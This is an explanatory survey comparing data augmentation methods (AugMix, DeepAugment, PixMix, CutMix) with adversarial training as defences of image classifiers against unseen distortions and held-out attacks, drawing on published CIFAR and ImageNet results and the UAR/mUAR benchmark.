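# Data augmentation and adversarial training as defences against unseen image distortions

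## The two defences and what counts as an unseen distortion

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers who study how these networks fail mostly use two collections of labelled pictures: ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand classes, and CIFAR-10, which has thumbnails in ten. The networks do well on unaltered pictures but can fail on altered ones. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images) of 95.01%. When they changed each test picture slightly, in a direction computed to mislead the network, accuracy fell to 0.00%.

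Two families of training methods aim to prevent this kind of collapse. Data augmentation trains the network on randomly altered copies of its pictures. Adversarial training trains it on pictures with small changes, computed at every step to raise its error. Each helps against the kind of distortion it trains on, but people who deploy a classifier rarely know in advance which distortions will occur. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019; almost completely changed in the 2023 version) gives the example of online advertisers, who perturb pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. The useful measure of a defence is therefore how well it protects against distortions it was not trained on.

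### Adversarial examples and the Lp limit

An adversarial example is an input that the network labels wrongly even though it is close to a correctly classified image. A network receives a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 values, three per pixel for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 1 (or between 0 and 255, as image files store them). The alteration to the image, written δ, is a list of the same length. An Lp norm measures how close the two images are by reducing δ to a single number, and an Lp limit requires that number to be at most a chosen ε.

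The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. An L∞ limit of 4/255 lets a stored value of 120 end up anywhere between 116 and 124, and all 150,528 values may change at once. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the list of changes, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the changes are spread evenly, an L2 limit of 5, with values on the 0-to-1 scale, lets every value move by about 0.013, or 3.3 of the 255 steps, slightly less than the L∞ limit allows. If they are confined to a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, each value in the patch can move by about 15 steps. The same limit also allows eight pixels to turn from black to white. An L∞ change that uses the full 4/255 everywhere has an L2 norm of 6.1 and breaks the L2 limit. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, so even a perfect defence under one limit would guarantee little under the other.

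Both limits are poor proxies for whether two images look the same to a person. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes no noticeable difference, yet it changes the pixel values along sharp edges by far more than 4/255. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the L∞ limit in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and called fuller notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for later research.

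### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on picture x with true label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. Mądry and colleagues put an adversary inside the average:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

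The inner maximum is found by attacking the current network, and the outer minimum by training it. A value near zero would mean that no change within the limit could fool the network on the training distribution, but it would not show whether the network resists changes outside the limit.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For CIFAR-10 they used ε = 8 and seven PGD steps of size 2, on the 0-to-255 scale. Each training step starts by adding random noise of at most 8 to every pixel value in a picture. The method then runs the network forward to get the loss and backward to get the gradient, which gives the direction that would raise the loss for each pixel value. It moves each value by 2 in that direction and pulls back any value more than 8 from the original. For example, a value that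 began at 120 and got a random start at 123 might move to 125, then 127, then 129, which the limit cuts to 128. After seven PGD steps, the method computes the loss on the altered picture and updates the weights as in ordinary training. The L2 version differs only in that each PGD step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the method shrinks δ back to length ε whenever it grows longer.

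Adversarial training is slow because each attack step needs a full forward and backward pass, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. A ten-step attack adds ten such passes to every update, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. On the CIFAR-10 network of Shafahi and colleagues, seven-step adversarial training took 5,418 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training.

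In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks on attacks that take a single large step instead of many small ones, which reduces the computation needed. When the step started from the unaltered image, the networks reached 85.18% clean accuracy but 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack with the same ε. A random starting point raised accuracy under that attack to 44.01%, but too large a step reduced it to 0.00% again. The networks that scored zero had learned to withstand only the particular changes used in training, although the test changes came from the same L∞ box. If robustness can fail to carry over from a weak attack to a strong one within the same limit, there is little reason to assume it carries over to snow or warping.

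Even done properly, adversarial training costs clean accuracy. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, where ordinary training of the same design reached 95.2% on clean pictures. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned this exchange into an adjustable setting with a variant known as TRADES, whose loss adds to the clean loss a penalty for any gap between the network's predictions f on the clean picture x and on its perturbed copy x′:

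L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · the maximum over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′))

Raising 1/λ from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.14% to 56.61% but reduced clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92%.

### Data augmentation, and average against worst loss

Data augmentation leaves the gradient with respect to the pixels out of it. The designer fixes a distribution T of changes, and training draws from it at random:

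minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the average over t drawn from T of L(θ, t(x), y) ]

Cutout, an early method, blanks out randomly chosen regions of an image. MixUp overlays two images and mixes their labels in the same ratio. AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix draw from richer sets of changes. Nearly all training uses some mild augmentation, and Mądry and colleagues also used random crops and flips when adversarially training their CIFAR-10 networks. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) groups Cutout and PGD examples together as two ways of enlarging the training data. Both do enlarge it, but augmentation picks each change at random, while adversarial training picks changes that exploit the network's current weaknesses, so it aims to minimise the maximum loss over the allowed changes rather than the average.

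For example, suppose a picture has a thousand possible alterations, and the loss is 0.1 on 999 of them and 9 on the last. The average loss is about 0.109, which leaves augmentation almost nothing to correct. The worst loss is 9, so adversarial training would focus on that one alteration until its loss was no longer the highest. Someone who meets alterations at random will rarely encounter the bad one, but an attacker will choose it.

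Zhang and colleagues construct a sharper example. Points lie evenly on a line, divided into stripes of width ε whose labels alternate between positive and negative. A classifier that matches the stripes makes no errors on clean points, but a shift of at most ε carries any point into a neighbouring stripe, so an attacker can make the classifier wrong every time. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong on half the points, with or without an attack. The classifier with the lowest average error therefore has the highest possible error under attack. Real photographs are a less extreme case, since a change of 4/255 does not turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, but the example proves that a low average loss does not guarantee a low worst-case loss.

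### Random corruptions, held-out attacks and the rule of the comparison

An unseen distortion is any image change that was absent from training. It can be a random corruption, such as blur, noise or fog, which does not depend on the model. ImageNet-C is the standard collection of these corruptions. It can also be a held-out attack, which is optimised against the model and is of a type the defender did not train on.

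The same visual effect can be a random distortion or an adversarial one. Kaufmann and colleagues write each of their distortions as a function A(x, δ), where x is the picture and δ is a set of hidden settings whose norm is limited. In their snow attack, δ controls the intensity of individual flakes. If δ is drawn at random, the result is an ordinary snowy picture. In the adversarial version, PGD passes gradients back through the snow function to find the flake intensities that most degrade the network's predictions. The unoptimised distortions reduce accuracy moderately, about as much as common corruptions do, while the optimised ones reduce it severely. Because the limit applies to δ rather than to the pixels, the pixels can change far more than any usual Lp limit would allow.

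Augmentation would presumably do better on random corruptions, and adversarial training on held-out attacks, because each objective resembles one of the tests. But neither objective includes snow, for example, so only experiments can show whether this guess is right.

Under Kaufmann and colleagues' rules, the defender may not train on any of the test attacks or block the computation of gradients, and the attacker has full access to the network, including its weights. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe the same arrangement as a game. They distinguish it from the usual setting, in which the defender knows the attack type beforehand, and from multi-attack robustness, in which the defender knows a list of several attack types.

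The rule excludes specific attacks from training but allows similar ones. The JPEG attack of Kaufmann and colleagues applies an L∞ limit to the compressed encoding of a picture, so it is much closer to ordinary Lp-bounded changes than their kaleidoscope attack, which lays coloured polygons over the image. Both count as held out for a network trained on Lp-bounded changes. Existing random corruptions also inspired four of the distortions (snow, fog, pixelation and JPEG), so an augmentation recipe could contain something similar without breaking the rule.

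mUAR and UA2, the scores in the two main comparisons, are worst-case within each attack type but averaged across types. A respectable average can easily hide a very low score on one type, and an attacker who can choose the type could pick that one. Dai and colleagues cite a broad benchmark in which the best defence kept only 3.3% accuracy against the attack that hurt it most.

### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

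The ban on blocking gradients exists because PGD relies on the gradient to find adversarial examples. If the gradient is useless, the attack fails, and the evaluator records high accuracy for a network that other methods would fool easily. This is called gradient masking, and it can happen by accident.

If a network gives the true class a score of 2 and its only rival a score of 0, the true class has a probability of 88%. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but it brings that probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients vanished in this way for almost every pixel value. Dividing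 its scores by a constant made the attack work again.

This was common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on broken gradients. Some used operations without a derivative, some added randomness at test time, and some ran computations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part. PGD adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues saw no sign of masking in it. They also list signs of masking, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, or an attack with no limit on distortion that still fails on some pictures.

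Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, which removes the hand-tuning that had allowed weak evaluations. It runs four attacks in their standard settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them using a loss that does not flatten when the network's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, only queries the network, so broken gradients do not affect it. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. It has since become the common yardstick. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard lists AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences.

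AutoAttack works within Lp limits, however, so it cannot test robustness to snow or kaleidoscope distortions. The held-out attacks of Kaufmann and colleagues run PGD on the hidden settings, so they depend on good gradients, and they have no gradient-free attack like Square as a backup. Kaufmann and colleagues did check that accuracy, averaged over all their models, keeps falling as the attacks get more steps and a larger ε. This check would expose an attack that does not work at all, but the average could still hide a single network with masked gradients.

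## How AugMix, DeepAugment, PixMix and CutMix alter training images

An augmentation method makes random changes to a picture and has a rule for labelling the result. AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix keep the original label, while CutMix blends the labels of two photographs. Dan Hendrycks is first author of the papers that introduced AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix. He also co-wrote the study of unforeseen adversaries by Kaufmann and colleagues, which is the main test of those three defences.

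### AugMix

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019) addresses the known problem that a network trained on one fixed distortion tends to memorise it and fail on others. A network trained on one kind of blur sometimes fails even on another kind. More variety should help, but applying many operations in sequence soon degrades an image until it no longer looks like a photograph. AugMix therefore averages the images produced by several short sequences of operations.

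The operations are simple edits such as rotating, shifting, posterising (reducing the number of brightness levels) and solarising (inverting the bright pixels). For each training picture, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws three weights that add up to 1, from a distribution (a Dirichlet with α = 1) that makes every such triple equally likely.
2. It builds three chains. Each chain applies one, two or three randomly chosen operations to the original picture, with random strengths.
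3. It adds up the three results pixel by pixel, using the weights.
4. It draws a number m between 0 and 1 and returns m times the original plus (1 − m) times the mixture.

Suppose a pixel has the value 120 on the 0-to-255 scale, and AugMix gives its three chains weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Chain 1 rotates the image, which moves a brighter part, with value 200, onto this pixel. Chain 2 shifts the image sideways, which brings in a value of 90, and then posterises to four levels, which rounds 90 down to 64. Chain 3 posterises to sixteen levels, which turns 120 into 112, and then inverts values above 100, which turns 112 into 143. The mixture is 0.5 × 200 + 0.3 × 64 + 0.2 × 143 = 147.8. If the original image's weight, m, is 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 147.8, or about 137.

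The pixel's value has changed by 17 steps, about four times what an L∞ limit of 4/255 allows. With m = 0.9 it would have changed by 3. AugMix therefore produces anything from near-copies to heavily altered images.

The second half of the method is a change to the loss. The network sees the original picture and two separately drawn AugMix copies, and it outputs three lists of class probabilities, p₀, p₁ and p₂. Training minimises

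L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂)

where L is the usual loss on the original picture with its label y, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree:

JS = ⅓ · [ KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ], with M = (p₀ + p₁ + p₂)/3

KL(p‖M) is the sum over all classes of p · log(p/M). It is zero when p equals the average prediction M and grows as the two diverge. With two classes, if the network gives the true class 90% on the original and 70% and 50% on the copies, M is 70% for that class. The three KL terms are then 0.116, 0 and 0.087, and JS, their average, is about 0.068. For every class, M is at least a third of each prediction, so JS cannot exceed log 3, about 1.1. One badly garbled copy therefore cannot dominate training, as it could under cross-entropy, which has no upper bound.

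AugMix uses the label y only for the original image. It trains the model to make the same prediction for the augmented copies as for the original, whatever that prediction is. The TRADES loss has the same structure, but TRADES searches for the copy whose prediction differs most from the original's, while AugMix draws its copies at random.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much each part of AugMix contributes on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. A network with ordinary training had an error rate of 26.9%. Training on one random chain per image reduced this to 17.0%, nearly two thirds of the full method's improvement, and adding the consistency loss reduced it to 14.7%. Mixing several chains without the consistency loss gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. Combining AugMix with Mixup gave 13.3%, worse than AugMix alone.

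### DeepAugment

AugMix edits pixels directly, whereas DeepAugment passes each image through a randomly damaged neural network. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method using two existing image-to-image networks: EDSR, which increases image resolution, and CAE, which compresses an image and reconstructs it.

DeepAugment damages both the network's weights and its activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. It may negate some weights, set them to zero, or flip and transpose them. It may also negate a random part of the activations, flip them or drop some of them, with a separate distortion at each layer. In the published pseudocode, each new picture has a 5% chance of triggering fresh weight damage, so about twenty pictures in a row share the same damaged weights, while the activation damage is new for every picture. The output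 still shows the same object, so the label stays the same, but its texture and fine detail change in ways that hand-written edits don't cover.

DeepAugment distorts the training images once, before the classifier starts training. Each of its two networks produces one distorted copy of ImageNet, and the classifier trains on both copies and the originals, about 3.8 million images in all. AugMix instead generates new distorted copies of an image each time it is used in training.

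A variant called Noise2Net removes this restriction. It passes the image through a small untrained network, adds the output to the image at a random strength, and draws new random weights for every batch. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the variants on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The error rate was 63.9% with ordinary training, 60.3% with EDSR alone, 58.5% with CAE alone, 57.8% with EDSR and CAE together, 57.6% with Noise2Net, and 56.0% with all three. The untrained network did as well as the two trained ones combined, so the benefit probably comes from the random filtering itself rather than from what EDSR and CAE learned about images.

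### PixMix

Noise makes a picture more random without adding structure. To add structure, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PIXMIX*, collected a mixing set of pictures with intricate patterns. It contains 14,230 fractals from the art site DeviantArt and 4,700 feature visualisations. A feature visualisation is an image computed to make one neuron of a trained network respond as strongly as possible, and it usually looks like a dense, repeating texture.

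PixMix starts with the training picture, which has a 50% chance of first receiving one simple edit of the AugMix kind. It then draws a number of mixing rounds from 0 to 4. In each round it picks, with equal chance, either a freshly edited copy of the same training picture or a picture from the mixing set, and blends it into the current image in one of two ways:

- additive: a · x + b · z
- multiplicative: xᵃ · zᵇ

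Here x is the current image, z is the picture to blend in, and a and b are random. Unlike the AugMix weights, a and b need not add up to 1. Adding a fractal gives something like a double exposure, and multiplying is closer to laying a patterned transparency over the photograph.

Under these rules, one picture in ten stays unchanged and about 61% of training pictures contain at least one fractal or feature visualisation. The label never changes, because a fractal belongs to no ImageNet class. PixMix needs about two operations per picture on average, while AugMix can need nine. It also doesn't use AugMix's consistency loss, which at least triples the memory per batch.

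### Methods that also mix labels: Mixup, CutMix and MoEx

Blending in a second photograph raises a problem that fractals do not, since the second photograph has a class of its own. Mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed, solves it with a single random ratio λ:

x̃ = λ · x_A + (1 − λ) · x_B
ỹ = λ · y_A + (1 − λ) · y_B

If λ is 0.7 and the pictures show a dog and a cat, every pixel is 70% dog picture and 30% cat picture, and the training label is 70% dog and 30% cat. A parameter α controls the distribution of λ. With α = 1, the CIFAR setting, all ratios are equally likely. On ImageNet, the best values of α were between 0.1 and 0.4, where most blends are close to one of the two originals. Mixing only pictures of the same class did not produce the same gains, so the method depends on the blended labels.

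In *CutMix*, Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) objected that Mixup pictures look unnatural throughout. CutMix instead replaces a rectangle of one photograph with the same region of another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. For example, if λ, the share of the first photograph that is kept, is 0.75, a 224 by 224 pixel picture of a dog receives a 112 by 112 pixel rectangle from a picture of a cat, and the label becomes 75% dog and 25% cat. The label is the same even if the rectangle contains only the lawn behind the cat. The method was mainly intended to improve accuracy on undistorted images. With ResNet-50, a standard medium-sized network, CutMix reduced the ImageNet error from 23.68% to 21.40%, compared with 22.58% for Mixup and 22.93% for Cutout.

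MoEx, short for moment exchange, comes from *On Feature Normalization and Data Augmentation* (2020) and mixes images inside the network. According to *A cascade network for Detecting COVID-19 using chest x-rays* (2020), the network computes picture A's features at an early layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, then gives them the mean and standard deviation of picture B's features. If A's features have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and B's have mean 10 and standard deviation 4, a feature value of 3 in A becomes 14. The features keep A's arrangement but take on B's overall level and spread. MoEx also blends the two labels, so that the network has to use the level and spread, which normalisation would otherwise discard.

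### Which test distortions stay unseen

AugMix took its operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the best combination of edits. Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout because they overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and added no noise or blur. This keeps ImageNet-C unseen, but AugMix does train on rotations and shifts, which appear in ImageNet-P, a companion set that measures whether predictions stay stable while a picture changes gradually. AugMix also made predictions much more stable under snow and zoom blur, so training on rotations and shifts cannot explain all of its gain on ImageNet-P.

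The case that DeepAugment's distortions are disjoint from those of ImageNet-C is weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues described them that way, and DeepAugment has no explicitly written noise or blur operation. But the PixMix paper, which also has Hendrycks as first author, classed EDSR and Noise2Net as noise-based augmentations, which can nearly overlap with the test corruptions and so may have an unfair advantage.

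The scores for each corruption support that suspicion. Each score is a network's error as a percentage of the error of AlexNet, an older network. DeepAugment reduced the score from 80 to 49 on Gaussian noise and from 83 to 47 on impulse noise, but only from 80 to 76 on zoom blur. Pixelation also has a counterpart among the held-out attacks. Its score fell from 77 to 46 with EDSR alone, a network for restoring low-resolution images.

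PixMix doesn't train on noise, but it does train on overlays, and several test distortions are also overlays. On ImageNet-C̄, a second set of ten random corruptions, it reduced the error from 86% to 48% on concentric sine waves, from 80% to 47% on waves of a single frequency and from 77% to 48% on plasma patterns. On refraction, which bends the image without covering it, the error fell only from 48% to 44%. PixMix therefore seems to protect best against distortions that resemble its training images.

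The kaleidoscope attack covers the picture with a pattern, as PixMix does, and hides parts of the object, as CutMix does. Unlike those methods, it optimises the overlay against the network. Kaufmann and colleagues tested such optimised overlays in 2023. None of the AugMix edits closely resembles snow.

### What the PixMix paper measured in 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues trained the same Wide ResNet with each augmentation on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, then measured errors on random corruptions and under attack. The attack was 20-step PGD with an L∞ limit of 2/255, a quarter of the limit Mądry and colleagues used. AugMix ran without its consistency loss to save memory, so the table understates how well the full method performs. All figures are error rates in percent.

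| Training | CIFAR-10, corruptions | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, corruptions | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.4 | 91.3 | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Cutout | 25.9 | 96.0 | 51.5 | 98.5 |
| Mixup | 21.0 | 93.3 | 48.0 | 97.4 |
| CutMix | 26.5 | 92.1 | 51.5 | 97.0 |
| AugMix | 12.4 | 86.8 | 35.4 | 95.6 |
| PixMix | 9.5 | 82.1 | 30.5 | 92.9 |

PixMix reduced errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by nearly two thirds, but raised accuracy under an adversarial attack only from 8.7% to 17.9%. The test included no adversarially trained network. The nearest comparison is Mądry and colleagues' network, which kept 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit four times as large. The architectures differ, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

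CutMix and Mixup did slightly worse than ordinary training under adversarial attack. In the original papers, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues had reported that Mixup improves robustness to adversarial examples, and Yun and colleagues that CutMix improves robustness to corruptions. In the PixMix tests, however, CutMix left the error on corruptions almost unchanged on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 1.5 points on CIFAR-100.

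PixMix's small gain in adversarial robustness appears to come from the images it mixes in. When Hendrycks and colleagues mixed each CIFAR-100 picture only with edited copies of itself, the error under PGD was 96.7%, within 0.1 points of ordinary training. Mixing with fractals alone gave 95.5%, and with feature visualisations alone 91.5%. Feature visualisations may have helped more because, like adversarial examples, they are images optimised against a trained network.

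*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) retested these methods with PGD attacks under the L2 and L∞ norms. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit, PixMix reduced the error from 77.7% to 65.2% and AugMix to 70.7%, while DeepAugment raised it to 91.1%. Under the L∞ attack, every network, including the ordinary one, had an error of at least 98%. How much augmentation helps against adversarial attacks therefore depends on the norm and strength of the attack.

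Yoo and Yoon attribute the differences to how many augmented copies stay close to the original image. On CIFAR-100, about 2% of AugMix copies were within an L2 distance of 0.1, compared with about 0.1% for PixMix and practically none for DeepAugment. This fits DeepAugment's poor CIFAR results, but it does not explain why PixMix gained more than AugMix.

For ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs (passes through the training set). Under the same 2/255 attack, accuracy fell to zero for every method they tested, so they left those results out of their tables. They reported the other measures for two adversarially trained networks in a separate comparison with noise-based methods. In the table below, mCE averages the AlexNet-relative scores over the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions. The flip rate is how often the prediction changes as an ImageNet-P image is gradually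 altered. Lower is better in every column.

| Training | Clean error (%) | mCE | ImageNet-C̄ error (%) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 78.2 | 61.0 | 58.0 |
| CutMix | 22.9 | 77.8 | 59.8 | 60.3 |
| AugMix, no consistency loss | 22.8 | 71.0 | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| DeepAugment, EDSR only | 23.5 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 44.6 |
| PixMix | 22.6 | 65.8 | 44.3 | 51.1 |
| Adversarial, L∞ limit 8/255 | 45.5 | 92.6 | 68.0 | 38.5 |
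| Adversarial, L2 limit | 37.2 | 85.5 | 64.9 | 29.2 |

PixMix improved on ordinary training on every reported measure, including clean accuracy. On ImageNet-C, the EDSR half of DeepAugment scored slightly better than PixMix, so whether PixMix leads depends on which methods count as competitors. PixMix was clearly ahead only on ImageNet-C̄, which includes the overlay distortions. Scores are also hard to compare across papers, because the same method gets different results. Ordinary training of a ResNet-50 has an mCE of 80.6 in the AugMix paper, 76.7 in the DeepAugment paper and 78.2 in the PixMix paper, while AugMix has 68.4, 65.3 and 71.0 respectively.

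Adversarial training nearly doubled the clean error in the L∞ case and made both corruption scores worse than ordinary training did. The PixMix paper states in its introduction that adversarial training improves only adversarial robustness, but the flip rates in its appendix contradict this. Both adversarially trained networks changed their predictions far less often than the PixMix network on ImageNet-P, which contains no adversarial changes. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because these two networks are much less accurate than the others, and a network that gave every picture the same label would never flip.

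## The first comparison, on 100 ImageNet classes

An earlier experiment, on 100 ImageNet classes, tested both defences against the same held-out attacks, which the PixMix experiments did not do. It comes from the first version of the study by Kaufmann and colleagues, written by Daniel Kang, Yi Sun, Dan Hendrycks, Tom Brown and Jacob Steinhardt. They published it in August 2019 and added a test of AugMix in a 2020 revision. Maximilian Kaufmann joined for the 2023 rewrite.

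The study grew out of a short paper from May 2019, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, in which Kang, Sun and colleagues trained networks against five types of attack and tested each network on all five, at six or seven strengths per type. Training against strong elastic warping improved accuracy under strong warping but lowered it under every other attack. Training within an L2 limit gave slightly lower accuracy under L∞ attacks than L∞ training did, but higher accuracy under the other types. The paper reported these results as a large grid of accuracies, with no common scale across attack types. Doubling ε may strengthen one type of attack much more than another, so the grid could not show how large the differences were. The longer study introduced a score to solve this problem.

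### The networks and the attacks

ImageNet-100 contains every tenth class of ImageNet at the full resolution of 224 by 224 pixels. Kang and colleagues used it to save computation, since using a tenth of the data roughly offsets the extra computation of ten-step adversarial training. Their ResNet-50 reached 86.7% clean accuracy after ordinary training. They then trained 48 copies against eight attacks, at a range of strengths.

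L∞ and L2 were the attacks that a defender could train on. The other six formed the test:

- L1 limits the sum of all the changes, which lets an attacker change a few values by a large amount. The largest limit, 612,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, is enough to move 2,400 of the picture's 150,528 values all the way from 0 to 255.
- Elastic warps the picture by shifting each pixel a short distance, with neighbouring pixels moving in similar directions.
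- JPEG alters the frequency values that the JPEG format stores in place of pixels.
- Fog adjusts the settings of an algorithm that normally draws random fog.
- Snow adjusts the intensity and direction of the flakes.
- Gabor covers the picture with striped noise and adjusts the orientation and other properties of the stripes.

Each attack pushes the network towards one randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder than causing just any error, so the accuracies in this study are higher than they would be under an unrestricted attack. Even so, the optimised snow caused more errors than heavy random snowfall, although its flakes were fainter.

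### How UAR and mUAR work

UAR, short for unforeseen adversarial robustness, measures one network against one attack. It compares the network's accuracy with what a defender could have achieved by training on that attack:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

Acc(A, ε) is the network's accuracy under attack A at size ε. ATA(A, ε), the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy under the same attack and size among ResNet-50s trained against A. The training size may differ from the test size, because training at another size sometimes works better. Kang and colleagues wrote in a summary published by OpenAI that a UAR near 100 on an unseen attack means the network does about as well as one whose designer knew the attack in advance.

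The mean score, mUAR, is the plain average over the six test attacks:

mUAR = ⅙ · [UAR(L1) + UAR(Elastic) + UAR(JPEG) + UAR(Fog) + UAR(Snow) + UAR(Gabor)]

The appendix lists the normalising accuracies for JPEG, from the smallest distortion size to the largest, as 85.0, 83.2, 79.3, 72.8, 34.8 and 1.1, which add up to 356.2. If a network's accuracies at those sizes are 84, 80, 70, 40, 5 and 0, which add up to 279, its UAR against JPEG is 100 × 279 / 356.2, or 78.3.

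The formula divides one sum by another instead of averaging six ratios, which keeps the score stable when accuracies are very low. Even networks trained against the JPEG attack had only 1.1% accuracy at the largest size. A network with 3.3% accuracy there would have a ratio of 3, which would add 50 points to its score if the ratios were averaged, whereas with sums it gains less than one point.

The drawback is that mild distortions dominate the score. The three smallest JPEG sizes account for 247.5 of the 356.2 points in the denominator, so a network that matched the specialists on those three and failed completely on the others would still score 69.

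The choice of sizes matters as much as the formula. Kang and colleagues describe a network trained on L2 changes that seems to resist elastic warping at small sizes but fails at large ones. To cover the whole range, they doubled ε repeatedly between two endpoints. At the lower end, adversarial training gave an accuracy within 3 points of the 87% that ordinary training reaches on unaltered pictures. At the upper end, the accuracy from adversarial training fell below 25% or the pictures confused people. From the sizes in between, they chose the six whose ATA values came closest to those for L∞ limits of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

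The match isn't always close. For Fog, adversarial training still reaches 64.7% accuracy at the largest distortion size, compared with 12.9% for L∞. The Fog values add up to 449.6, so the accuracies that gave a UAR of 78.3 against JPEG would give only 62.1 against Fog. The score is lower by design, because a defender who knew about the fog attack could have done much better against it.

Kang, Sun and colleagues published the attack sizes, normalising accuracies and trained networks in their code repository, *advex-uar*, so anyone can compute a new network's mUAR without doing any adversarial training. This takes 36 evaluations, six sizes for each of six attacks.

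### Adversarial training against L∞ or L2

The table shows the networks that Kang and colleagues trained against a single Lp attack. Both kinds of ε are on the 0-to-255 scale, so an L2 limit of 150 is about 0.6 on the 0-to-1 scale, and a limit of 2,400 is about 9.4. If the attacker spreads the changes evenly, these limits let each value move by about 0.4 and 6 steps respectively.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR against L∞ | UAR against L2 | mUAR |
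|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L∞, ε = 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 150 | 86.6 | 38.0 | 49.4 | 27.1 |
| L2, ε = 300 | 85.9 | 49.7 | 60.1 | 33.3 |
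| L2, ε = 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, ε = 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, ε = 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

L∞ training improves robustness to held-out attacks up to ε = 4, where the mUAR peaks at 42.3. The mUAR then falls to 31.8 at ε = 32, while the score against L∞ attacks keeps rising until ε = 16. Testing only with L∞ attacks would make the network trained at ε = 16 look far better than the one trained at ε = 4, although it does worse on the held-out attacks and on L2.

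Lost clean accuracy explains part of this decline, since a network that misclassifies an unaltered picture will usually misclassify the distorted one too. But between ε = 4 and ε = 32, clean accuracy fell by about 16% of its value, while the mUAR fell by 25%. The L2 network with ε = 4,800 had even lower clean accuracy, 68.3%, but still had an mUAR of 50.5. Kang and colleagues concluded that strong L∞ training fits the network to L∞ changes and makes it less robust to other kinds.

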